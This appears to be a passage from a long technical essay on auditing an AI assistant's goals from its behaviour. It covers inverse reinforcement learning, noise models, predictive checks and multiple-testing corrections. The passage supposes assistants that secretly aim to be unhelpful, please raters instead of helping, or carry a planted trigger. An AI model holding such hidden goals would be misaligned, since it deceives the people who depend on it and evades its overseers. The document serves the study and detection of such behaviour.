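Reversing a sensible goal adds just as little to the length of the description. Suppose that a planner p and a reward function R give a reasonable account of the assistant as helpful but prone to error on tax questions. A second planner could flip the sign of any reward function and then proceed exactly as p would. Given −R, this planner produces the same policy, because the two minus signs cancel. The program grows by only two sign changes, so an assistant that aims to be unhelpful, but is almost always wrong about how, takes about as long to describe as one that aims to help.

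Description length could rank the accounts of World B because they gave different probabilities to the same deviations. But compatible pairs all produce the same policy, so observing that policy cannot favour one pair over another.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their argument is about people. A full account of human irrationality would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions about rationality that different cultures, and even the same person on different days, answer differently. The argument may not apply well to an artificial agent with simpler faults. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on this argument, though it does require a programming language in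 which flipping a sign adds little to a program's length.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People nevertheless constantly judge each other's aims and lapses, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, people assume that someone who fails at an achievable task did not necessarily want to fail. The Boltzmann model makes a much stronger assumption, that every departure from the goal is unsystematic. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find assumptions that are weaker than this but stronger than simplicity alone.

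Observers have evidence about AI systems that nobody has about people. Developers choose the training data and the reward signal, and they can test what the system can do. This gives them reasons for their normative assumptions. A system that solves new problems whenever someone asks is unlikely to be systematically acting against its own goals. If the training data contained little tax law, bad tax answers look like mistakes. A competing goal becomes more plausible if raters favoured answers that mentioned a certain product during training.

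But an auditor who knows the training reward may still not know the model's goal. Training rewards behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to the behaviour that training produces as much as to any other. A model that learned to be helpful and one that learned to please its raters may have earned the same reward throughout. The training record makes some pairs of planner and reward more likely than others, but the auditor still has to defend the assumptions used to infer a goal from it.

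### How wrong a noise model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) determined exactly how wrong an auditor's assumed noise model can be before the inferred goal is wrong too. Their results cover three standard models and assume unlimited data. They used two standards of success: the weaker requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

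| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates when only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates when the full order matters |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | Cannot recover the order even if correct |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action is possible and the best are the most probable | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (the agent also values being unpredictable) | No simple description known | A wrong weight on unpredictability only |

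In World B the helpful answer is the most probable one in every class, even on tax questions, where its probability is 80%. The Boltzmann model therefore correctly identifies helping everywhere as the best policy. (Strictly, the theorem requires every action to have positive probability, but Skalse and Abate expect sensible algorithms to treat a probability of zero as a very small one.) However, the model can get the full order of policies wrong. With a single β for all classes, it implies that more frequent deviations lose less reward, so the auditor will conclude that the assistant minds a bad tax answer less than a bad translation. This is false if the real cause is ignorance of tax law. The theorem's tolerance for a wrong β doesn't cover a β that drops on tax questions, because that is a different noise model.

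The weaker standard is of little use for finding a competing goal. A second goal with a strength of 0.7, opposing a first goal with a strength of 1, leaves the best policy unchanged, so an inference can meet this standard and still miss the second goal. An inference can also find a goal that doesn't exist. If deviations on tax questions rose above 50%, the Boltzmann model would imply that the assistant prefers bad tax answers, even if it was only confused.

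Two less familiar assumptions also matter. The *discount rate* is how much less the agent values a reward that comes later, and the *dynamics* are what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate proved that almost no natural model is robust to an error in either, even when only the best policies matter. This first analysis counted any difference between reward functions as a failure, so the resulting errors in the inferred reward might still have been small.

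Skalse and Abate (2024) measured their size in a sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in exactly the opposite order. For the Boltzmann model, and for any other in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward function a distance of almost 1. For example, with β = 1, an agent that values the first of two actions 0.01 more than the second chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one that values it 0.01 less chooses it 49.75% of the time. A sample of a thousand choices could not reliably distinguish these agents, although their preferences are opposite.

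An error in the discount rate, however slight, can produce a distance of about 0.5, which means that the inferred goal is nearly unrelated to the true one. The theorem applies to an agent that works through a long task, but not to one whose actions don't affect what it faces next, such as an assistant that answers unconnected questions. A wrong β is harmless in both cases.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they show that the standard models come without a guarantee, but not how often the inference goes badly wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, provide some evidence on this from simulated agents whose goals and biases they had set. When they assumed Boltzmann noise for agents with systematic biases, the inferred goals could be worse than the initial guess made before observing any behaviour.

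One of their examples is a short-sighted agent on a small grid, with a large reward far away and a smaller one close by. The agent plans at most four steps ahead, so it goes for the smaller one. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice makes sense only if the agent values the smaller reward nearly as much as the larger one, so the observer gets the agent's preferences wrong. Watching more trips makes the observer more confident in the error, because the agent makes the same choice each time.

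In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount inferred the goal much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a goal than perfectly rational behaviour does. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever the goal, so its behaviour gave almost no information about which goal it had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when it cared enough about speed, and its behaviour gave about one of the two bits needed to identify the goal. The environments were small and the agents simulated, but the result is a reason to model systematic errors before discarding them as noise.

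### Making the misfit visible

Researchers often fix β in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) inferred it together with the goal, so that a low β could indicate that the true goal was missing from their list. Their robot computes the probability of every combination of goal and β, given what a person has shown it. If the most likely β is below a chosen threshold under every goal, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Since only the product of β and value affects behaviour, they first put all the goals on the same scale. Otherwise a β of 2 under one goal could mean the same as a β of 4 under another.

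Bobu and colleagues illustrated the method with a robot arm that learns to carry a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's possible goals were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Given a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right goal with the highest available β. When a person demonstrated the same thing less exactly, it still inferred the right goal, but with a somewhat lower β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the possible goals. The probability spread over all the goals, with the lowest values of β.

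That last demonstration served its own goal perfectly, but it produced the same low β we would expect from someone moving the arm at random. A low β therefore shows that the available goals don't explain the behaviour, but not whether an unlisted goal would.

A high β is also weak reassurance. In World B, β is 4.6 for the whole record because 99% of the answers fit helpfulness, and no sensible threshold would flag a value that high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when a listed goal explains the input fairly well, the robot may end up "confusing misspecification for slight noise in the human input". A richer list of goals makes this more likely. The only remedy they see is much more input, since each action might fit some goal on the list, but eventually no single goal will fit them all.

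Another approach, proposed in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024), is to let β vary with the situation. In World B, β would be very high for 19 classes and 1.4 for tax questions, so the auditor would see where the misfit is. But Lerner's formula multiplies the reward weights by the reliability weights, and data from only one agent can't separate them. Lerner's solution is to observe several agents that share a goal but are unreliable in different situations, and to treat whatever they have in common as the goal.

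Several models with the same training objective might serve as such a group if they all learned the same goal. If only one of them had acquired a competing goal, the method would count the effects of that goal as unreliability in that model. Lerner did not run most of the planned experiments, but a preliminary test in a simple simulated grid recovered the weights that had generated the behaviour.

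Lerner also points to Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution, which applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single actions. The agent in effect draws its quirks once and keeps them, so past deviations help to predict future ones. Suppose an observer has seen 30 deviations in the first 150 tax questions. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model with a β of 4.6, the observer still predicts a 1% chance of deviation on the next tax question. With a distribution over policies, the observer shifts towards policies that often fail on tax questions and predicts a chance closer to 20%. The observer still doesn't learn whether the quirk is a mistake or a goal.

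### Inferring the goals of language models

In October 2025, overlapping groups of researchers published two methods for inferring what language models have learned to pursue. Both use two versions of a model, from before and after training that made it less toxic. For each prompt, they collect one reply from each version, treat the later version's reply as the preferred one, and look for a reward function that explains these preferences. Since the researchers ran the training themselves, they can compare the inferred reward function with the one they used.

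*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the pairs of replies that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. These "failures" are close to what we call deviations. The algorithm adds a second component to the reward, trains it only on the failures, and requires a clearer separation between the two replies' scores. Failure-aware inference therefore treats the misfit as information about the goal, whereas the Boltzmann model would attribute it to noise.

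On 10,000 comments from a separate dataset, only the failure-aware reward was right in 1,001 cases, and only the standard one was right in 457. Patel and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to retrain the original model. Toxicity fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward and 9% with a standard one, compared with 4% for the reward used in the first training.

Better predictions did not always mean a more accurate goal. The version that found its failures without outside labels was the best at classification, scoring 0.92 against 0.89 for the comparable standard method (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But it was farther from the true reward, at a distance of 0.82 compared with 0.71. Patel and colleagues describe this version as the closest to the true reward, which contradicts their own results table. When outside labels identified the failures, the distance fell to 0.63.

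Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra demands reduce the number of reward functions that fit, but any extra demand would do this, even a mistaken one. In World A, the algorithm would try to learn about the reward function from 100 scattered accidents. They concede that their rule for finding failures may misclassify ambiguous preferences as errors.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over reward functions, which shows how much ambiguity remains. Their noise model is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the equivalent of β fixed in advance. They add the data in five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round produced. For a model with a billion parameters, the logarithm of the distribution's volume was −196 with a single round and −897 with five. The share of pairs ranked correctly hardly changed,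 from 76% to 75%.

The method had therefore become much more certain about the reward function but still misranked a quarter of the pairs. Bou and colleagues divide the remaining uncertainty into ambiguity about the reward and randomness in the preferences. For single replies, they attribute most of it to texts that are inherently hard to classify. That may be right, but their reward functions are weighted sums of fixed text features, and a pattern that these functions can't express would also be counted as randomness. They note that poor features can hide structure in the task.

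The distribution is more useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, uncertainty about the reward separated the altered cases from the clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88 on the same scale, while the toxicity of the replies separated them barely better than chance. They also retrained the model with the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", but rewards from later rounds gave fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward. The inferred reward can therefore replace the original on this task, but this result doesn't rule out other goals, since the prompts were chosen to bring out toxicity and the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters.

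### A known goal with unknown beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives bounds on how well an observer can predict a system that has a known goal and always takes the action it believes best. The paper also assumes that the system is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where people have observed it. This assumption is reasonable for a system trained by reinforcement learning in that environment.

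The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. About 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures all of them, and treatment 0 cures half. The system is then moved to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Its choice now depends on its beliefs about how the other 60% would respond with healthy blood pressure, and those beliefs can't be inferred from its record. It may believe that treatment 1 would now cure 80% of all patients and treatment 0 only 20%. The record fits equally well with the belief that treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%.

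The bounds come from assuming the worst about the patients nobody has observed in this condition. An observer can be sure that the system won't choose treatment 0 only if

(share of all patients cured by treatment 1 while healthy in blood pressure) > (the same share for treatment 0) + (share whose blood pressure was not healthy)

Here this would require 0.4 to exceed 0.2 + 0.6. The perceived advantage of treatment 1 can be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

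The left side of the inequality can't exceed the share of patients who already had healthy blood pressure. The observer can therefore exclude a treatment only if that share is more than half. At the first clinic it was 40%, so the observer could not have excluded any treatment from the clinic's record, however many patients it contained.

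## Statistical checks: does goal plus noise fit the data?

An auditor who hypothesizes that an assistant aims to be helpful, with 1% noise, can test this without naming a competing goal. Under this hypothesis, each request has a probability of producing a deviation, and these probabilities determine what a record of 10,000 requests should look like. If the record differs from this, the goal or the noise model is wrong.

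### Residuals class by class

A *raw residual* is an observation minus its prediction. If a deviation counts as 1 and anything else as 0, each deviation has a raw residual of 0.99 and every other request has one of −0.01. These residuals are the same in World A and World B, so the auditor can't use them to tell the worlds apart without grouping them by class. With 500 requests per class, the expected number of deviations in each class is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. In World B, the count for tax questions is 42.7 standard deviations above 5, and the count for each of the other 19 classes is 2.2 standard deviations below 5.

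The *chi-squared statistic* adds up the squares of these standardized gaps:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / (E·(1 − p))

Here O is the observed number of deviations in a class, E is the expected number (5) and p is the overall rate (1%). In World B the tax questions contribute 1,823 and each of the other classes about 5, for a total of 1,919. If every class had the same chance of a deviation, as in World A, the statistic would be 19 on average and would exceed 30 in only about one record in twenty. (The 19 is the number of *degrees of freedom*. It is one less than the number of classes because the auditor estimated the overall rate from the same record.)

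The test's result depends on how the auditor groups the requests. Suppose the auditor sorts World B's requests into 20 groups by the user's region, and tax questions make up a twentieth of the requests in each. Every group then has 25 tax questions and about 5 deviations. The statistic comes to about 15, which is even lower than in World A, because an equal share of tax questions makes the groups more alike than chance would. The deviations are as structured as before, but grouping by region hides the structure. The auditor could try many groupings, but would then need to correct for running many tests.

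A high statistic can also mislead. Counts that vary more than the noise model allows are *overdispersed*. The usual measure of overdispersion is the statistic divided by its degrees of freedom, which is about 1 in World A and 101 in World B. Suppose an assistant is equally error-prone in every class but makes each mistake four times in the same conversation. Its 100 deviations come from only 25 independent errors, and the statistic will average about 77. The deviations do have structure, since one predicts the next, but the auditor would be wrong to attribute it to the classes. Counting conversations instead of requests would bring the statistic back to the level expected from noise.

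### Simulating behaviour from the hypothesis

For statistics less convenient than chi-squared, the auditor can find out what to expect by simulation. This is a *posterior predictive check*. According to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), every predictive check needs a distribution from which to simulate data, a function that summarises a dataset in one number, and a real dataset to compare. For the assistant, the steps are as follows:

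1. Fit the hypothesis. With 100 deviations in 10,000 requests, the plausible deviation rates run from about 0.8% to 1.2%.
2. Draw one of these rates according to its plausibility, simulate 10,000 requests with it, and repeat this a thousand times.
3. Calculate the chosen statistic for each simulated record and for the real one.
4. Find the share of simulated records whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. This share is the posterior predictive p-value.

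A simpler version, which *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes as the frequentist one, uses the single best estimate of 1% in every simulation.

The choice of statistic matters more than the choice of version. The total number of deviations is useless because the auditor fitted the rate to it. The simulated records will also have about 100 deviations, so the p-value will be close to 0.5 in both worlds. The largest number of deviations in any one class is a much better statistic, because it is usually 9 or 10 in simulated records but 100 in World B.

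Detecting clustering in time requires a different statistic, such as the number of back-to-back pairs of deviations. If 100 deviations fall at random among 10,000 requests in chronological order, there will be about one such pair. Thirty pairs would suggest that deviations come in bursts, perhaps because a conversation went wrong or because the developer changed the system for an afternoon.

The direction of deviations is the statistic most relevant to competing goals, since a goal should pull deviations towards some outcome. Suppose all 100 bad tax answers misstate the amount owed. If the errors have no preferred direction, about 50 will be too low, with a standard deviation of 5. If 80 are too low, that is six standard deviations above the expected number, which undirected noise can't plausibly explain. But an assistant that always forgets the same surcharge would also produce this pattern,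 so direction alone doesn't distinguish a goal from a systematic mistake. The auditor also has to decide in advance what undirected noise would look like, because "1% noise" doesn't specify it.

A failed check may mean the hypothesis could never have produced the data, or only that the auditor estimated its parameters badly. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the check can't distinguish these cases, and that passing it is not enough to validate a model.

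### Using the same record twice

Step 1 weakens the check because the auditor has already adjusted the hypothesis to fit the record it is then compared with. As *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains, posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5 even when the hypothesis is true. A calibrated p-value would fall below 0.05 in 5% of records under a true hypothesis, but posterior predictive p-values usually do so less often. They are also too high when the hypothesis is false, and *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) concludes that the checks therefore fail to detect bad models.

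*Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that in some cases a test based on the p-value can instead reject a correct hypothesis up to twice as often as intended. The simpler version uses the data twice and also ignores the uncertainty in its single best estimate. Yet *Rejoinder* (2008), a contribution to a debate about such checks, defends it as the less conservative of the two. The simpler version's simulated records vary less, so an unusual real record stands out more.

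Suppose World A's 10,000 requests consist of 1,000 prompts sent ten times each, and the auditor fits a separate deviation rate to every prompt. Roughly 95 prompts get a rate of 10% or more, and the rest get zero. Records simulated from this hypothesis look much like the real one, so the hypothesis passes the check. But if the auditor sends all the prompts ten more times, about 90% of the new deviations will come from prompts with a fitted rate of zero, which should never deviate under the hypothesis.

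Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, propose fitting the hypothesis to one part of the data and comparing its simulations with another part. They prove that this gives calibrated p-values under standard conditions. In one of their examples, a regression with 100 coefficients and only 50 observations fitted its data closely but predicted badly. The ordinary check accepted this model, but the held-out check rejected it. They also show that the ordinary check can still miss a bad model even with corrected p-values.

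Holding data back leaves less for fitting, which can reduce the power of the check. This is a serious problem in a study of people, but an auditor of an AI system can simply collect a second record. For example, *PosteriorBench* (2026) uses a billion labelled responses from one small language model, enough to include behaviours as rare as one in 100,000.

### A check on language models playing a game

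Researchers have seldom applied predictive checks to the behaviour of language models. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did so in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, using the inspection game. In each round, the player, acting as an employee, chose whether to work or shirk, and an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player, so the player had to anticipate its choices to earn points.

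Sohail and colleagues fitted several theories of how a player might choose. In one, the player simply repeats whatever has worked before. In another, the player also considers how their own moves will influence the opponent. They then used the theory that best predicted the players' choices to simulate play, with each move based on the simulated history so far. A statistic passed if more than 97.5% of the simulated results came within 0.05 of the observed value on a scale from 0 to 1.

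| Player | Best-scoring theory | Rounds worked (observed / simulated) | Changes of choice (observed / simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Strategist | 34% / 35% | 46% / 48% |
| DeepSeek | Simple learner | 1.4% / 66% | 0.4% / 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Simple learner | 4.8% / 59% | 4.4% / 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | Strategist | 34% / 32% | 53% / 43% |

DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round. Of the available theories, the simple learner best predicted DeepSeek's choices from its actual history. But when the learner played on its own, it learned that working earned more points. Its average payoff, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for DeepSeek. The best-scoring theory therefore described DeepSeek badly, and comparing the theories with each other could not have shown this. Noise around the goal of earning points does not explain the behaviour either, since DeepSeek gave up points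 in the same way round after round.

GPT-5's result is closer to what an auditor of a capable system might face. The strategist matched how often GPT-5 worked and how many points it earned, but GPT-5 switched between choices more often than the strategist did. Overall rates can fit well even when the order of the choices contains a pattern. The models tested are older and played only one artificial game, and Sohail and colleagues did not investigate what the extra switching was for.

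### How much a goal leaves out

With enough data, an auditor can reject almost any hypothesis. Suppose the assistant deviates 1.1% of the time in one class and 1% in the other 19. This difference is too small to detect in 10,000 requests, but in 10 million it raises the chi-squared statistic from about 19 to about 67. No noise model is exactly right, so it is more useful to ask how much of the predictable behaviour the hypothesis misses.

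Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, answer this with a ratio:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a simple rule that any sensible theory should beat. A lookup table provides an estimate of the best achievable error. It has one row for each distinct situation and predicts the average response seen there. The table is built from nine tenths of the data and scored on the remaining tenth, and the process is repeated until every tenth has been used as the test. If the table were scored on the same data used to build it, a table with one row per observation would appear perfect.

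One of their datasets contains 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries. The naive rule, that people value a lottery at its average payout, has a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, has an error of 67.38. That is close to the lookup table's error of 65.58, so prospect theory is 95% complete. Expected utility theory, with an error of 99.67, is only 11% complete. Most of prospect theory's remaining error comes from people valuing the same lottery differently, which no theory can predict from the lottery alone.

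In another dataset, people tried to imitate a fair coin. The best theory predicted the eighth toss from the first seven with an error of 0.2492, compared with 0.25 for a naive guess and 0.2441 for a lookup table. The theory was only 14% complete, meaning it achieved 14% of the table's improvement over guessing, so it missed much of the structure in sequences that might have passed for random.

The lowest achievable error depends on which features the table includes. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the lottery players into three groups by their answers to a few other lotteries, the table's error fell to 55.45, because part of what had counted as irreducible noise was a difference between groups.

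For the assistant, completeness depends heavily on the choice of naive rule. If the naive rule gives every request a 50% chance of a deviation, its mean squared error is 0.25. In World B, "helpful, with 1% noise" has an error of 0.0099, and a lookup table by class has one of 0.008. The hypothesis is then 99.2% complete, even though it misses the crucial fact that deviation rates differ between classes. If the naive rule is instead the overall deviation rate, it is identical to the hypothesis, so completeness is zero. An auditor studying the residual should use the overall rate. In World A, the table would do no better than that rate, because there would be no predictable variation left to explain.

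A lookup table needs many observations per row, but nearly every real prompt is unique. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the usual alternative, which is to use a flexible machine-learning predictor's error as an estimate of the best achievable error. If the predictor predicts fresh data better than the goal-plus-noise hypothesis does, the residual is structured. If it doesn't, a better predictor or a larger sample might still find structure. For a fixed set of prompts, an auditor can instead fill the table by running each prompt many times.

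### Theories that fit anything

A theory can also be complete because it rules nothing out. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, in which the assistant wants to do exactly what it does, leaves no residual. To detect this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure a theory's *restrictiveness* in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020). They generate random datasets that satisfy only weak conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. They then fit the theory to each dataset and divide its error by that of the naive rule. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. It is 0 for a theory that fits every dataset perfectly and 1 for one that never beats the naive rule.

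Prospect theory has a restrictiveness of only 0.29. It is 95% complete on real valuations of lotteries with gains, but it is also 71% complete on invented valuations, so its success is less impressive than it first appeared. A theory of how people play unfamiliar games is much more restrictive, at 0.93, and is 73% complete on real choices. It assumes that players expect their opponent to move at random and that they choose their own moves by the Boltzmann formula, with a single parameter that plays the role of β.

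By this measure, giving the assistant a separate β for each class explains almost nothing. Twenty parameters can match nearly any set of 20 deviation rates, so a perfect fit to World B was guaranteed.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) goes further by scoring theories with parameters taken from earlier studies instead of fitting them to the data. On the lottery data, prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which people dislike outcomes that fall short of what they expected, kept only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting. A developer could apply the same standard by stating the expected deviation rate, and where deviations should occur, before testing the assistant.

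Completeness and restrictiveness don't determine which of two theories is better when one fits better and the other rules out more. Cueva resolves this by expressing both measures in terms of description length, so an auditor can add the length due to a theory's flexibility to the length needed to describe its remaining errors.

The same concern applies to auditors' tools. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) extends restrictiveness to procedures whose possible outputs nobody can list, including language models and agents that write code. On lottery data, a language model and a code-writing agent were almost equally complete, but the agent was much better at fitting invented rules. Before asking such an agent to explain a residual, an auditor could give it scrambled records and see how often it still offers an explanation.

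### Comparing a theory with a trained network

Once a check has failed, the natural next step is to read through the cases that the hypothesis predicted worst. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, show why this works badly in large datasets. Let f(x) be the true average response in situation x and g(x) the theory's prediction. Each observation y is f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². The average squared raw residual is then

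E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the theory's error, and the second is noise. As the number of situations grows, the most extreme noise values become more extreme, while the theory's errors stay the same size. The top of the list therefore fills up with deviations caused mostly by noise.

Agrawal and colleagues instead train a neural network on the data and compare the theory with the network's predictions, written f̂. They call the differences *smoothed residuals*. The name *scientific regret minimization* reflects the idea that a theory should answer only for errors it could have avoided. By their analysis, smoothed residuals are a better guide than raw ones when

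E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²] < σ²

The squared term is the network's error, which shrinks as the training data grow. The other term measures how strongly the network's errors correlate with the theory's. This inequality can't be the only requirement, because a network that had only learned to copy the theory would also satisfy it, and its smoothed residuals would all be zero. Since f is unknown, in practice Agrawal and colleagues waited until the network predicted new decisions better than the theory did.

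In both worlds, the hundred largest raw residuals are the hundred deviations, at 0.99 each. In World B, a good network would give every tax question a smoothed residual of 0.19, including the 400 that the assistant answered well. In World A, all of its smoothed residuals would be close to zero.

The main application was to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a driverless car should kill. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions that were between two groups of pedestrians. Their theory gave each type of character a value, subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and turned the totals into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. It predicted 75.6% of decisions in new dilemmas, and the network predicted 76.8%.

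The largest raw residual came from a dilemma between four people and four animals. Of 649 participants, 99.4% chose to kill the people, whereas the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did so. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the data for this dilemma were noisy and disregarded them. They were probably right not to change a theory of morality because of this result, but sampling noise can't explain it, and a recording error seems more likely. If the true share were 16.8%, a result of 99.4% among 649 independent participants would be more than 50 standard deviations away.

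The smoothed residuals were more useful. The largest ones involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, where the car would have to swerve to save the person. Because the theory penalised both illegal crossing and swerving, it predicted that most participants would let the person die, but most saved the person. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours people over animals in all circumstances, and another that favours the young over the old. After four rounds of additions, the theory predicted 76.8% of decisions, as many as the network, and every term still had a plain meaning.

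Because they had found these patterns by searching, they tested three of them in preregistered experiments, with 2,086 recruits:

- Participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
- Participants were more lenient towards children crossing illegally on their own than towards children accompanied by an adult. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and so was one of the eight comparisons where the researchers had expected none.
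- When there was no crossing signal, participants treated people they valued less, such as men compared with women, almost as if they were crossing illegally. All four predicted differences appeared, and none of the four comparisons expected to show no difference did.

These data are about people, but the method also works for AI systems, where the confirmation step is much faster. An auditor who suspects that an assistant gives bad advice about one kind of deduction can write several hundred new questions about it and have the answers the same day.

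Being able to repeat a question matters most for cases like the 99.4% dilemma. A network smooths over a single exception among 45 similar situations, but a planted trigger would look exactly like such an exception. Agrawal and colleagues could not ask the same 649 people again, whereas an auditor can rerun the exact prompt a thousand times and then change it one word at a time to find what causes the deviation.

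## Statistical search: what the deviations have in common

In World B, the auditor only had to sort the requests by class to see the pattern. A real investigator may have a handful of deviations and no idea whether the topic, the wording, the user or something else triggers them. The investigator therefore has to try many features, and trying enough of them will turn up a pattern even in pure noise.

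Millhouse's example of a dead salmon shows how easily this happens. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference between the photographs and the rest periods. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of p < 0.001 about 130 will pass by chance. A cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column passed. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even with an error limit of 25% instead of the usual 5%.

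This mistake was common. Of 260 comparable studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, about a quarter reported no correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false positives in research on the internal workings of neural networks, and argues that this research has more fundamental problems than a missing correction.

### Three deviations and a thousand features

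Suppose an assistant has deviated three times, and all three requests mention a spouse, as 5% of requests do. The probability that three randomly chosen requests would all mention one is 0.05³, or 0.000125. That would be strong evidence if the auditor had suspected this feature beforehand. But if the auditor checked 1,000 features that are each present in 5% of requests, the expected number of such coincidences is 1,000 × 0.000125 = 0.125. Up to one auditor in eight would then find a feature shared by all three requests even if the deviations were random, so the result is weak evidence of a pattern. If the assistant deviated a fourth time, on another request that mentions a spouse, the expected number would fall to about 0.006.

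| Deviations that all share the feature | Chance for one feature | Expected coincidences among 1,000 features | Features the auditor can search at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.125 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.006 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0003 | 160,000 |

Each further deviation that shares a 5% feature lets the auditor search 20 times as many features. The number of ordinary requests hardly matters, because even ten million of them would only make the estimate that 5% mention a spouse more precise. Common features take more deviations to detect than rare ones. If half of all requests have a feature, a search of 1,000 such features needs 15 deviations that all share it. Some deviations can lack the feature. If six of ten share a 5% feature, the corrected figure is about 0.003, but with five of ten it is 0.06.

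Often the auditor has no list of features and simply reads the three requests. Perhaps they all contain a semicolon, or all quote a price ending in 9. It is tempting to treat this as a single test, since the auditor only checked one feature. But the auditor would have been just as struck by any of a great many other coincidences, and all of those belong to the search. If there were 10,000 of them, each as rare as the spouse, we would expect more than one to turn up by chance. Nobody knows the true number, so a feature devised after reading the deviations is a suggestion for what to test next. (A two-part code charges for the same thing when it counts the bits needed to name the feature.)

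### Corrections and their costs

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of features searched, which is how 0.000125 became 0.125. It limits the probability of even one false alarm in the whole search, whether or not the features are related. However, it makes real patterns harder to detect, because with 1,000 features a p-value has to be below 0.00005 to be significant at the 5% level.

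As Bennett and colleagues point out, this correction is needlessly strict when the tests overlap, as they do for neighbouring voxels. If the 1,000 features are really 333 sets of three synonyms, the search runs only 333 distinct tests, and the corrected p-value for three deviations is 0.042. An auditor can allow for overlap by drawing three requests at random from the whole record, checking whether they share any feature this rare, and repeating the draw thousands of times. The corrected p-value is the fraction of draws in which they do. The same method works when a person or a language model looks for the pattern. If they can explain what three random requests have in common just as convincingly, their explanation of the deviations is weak evidence.

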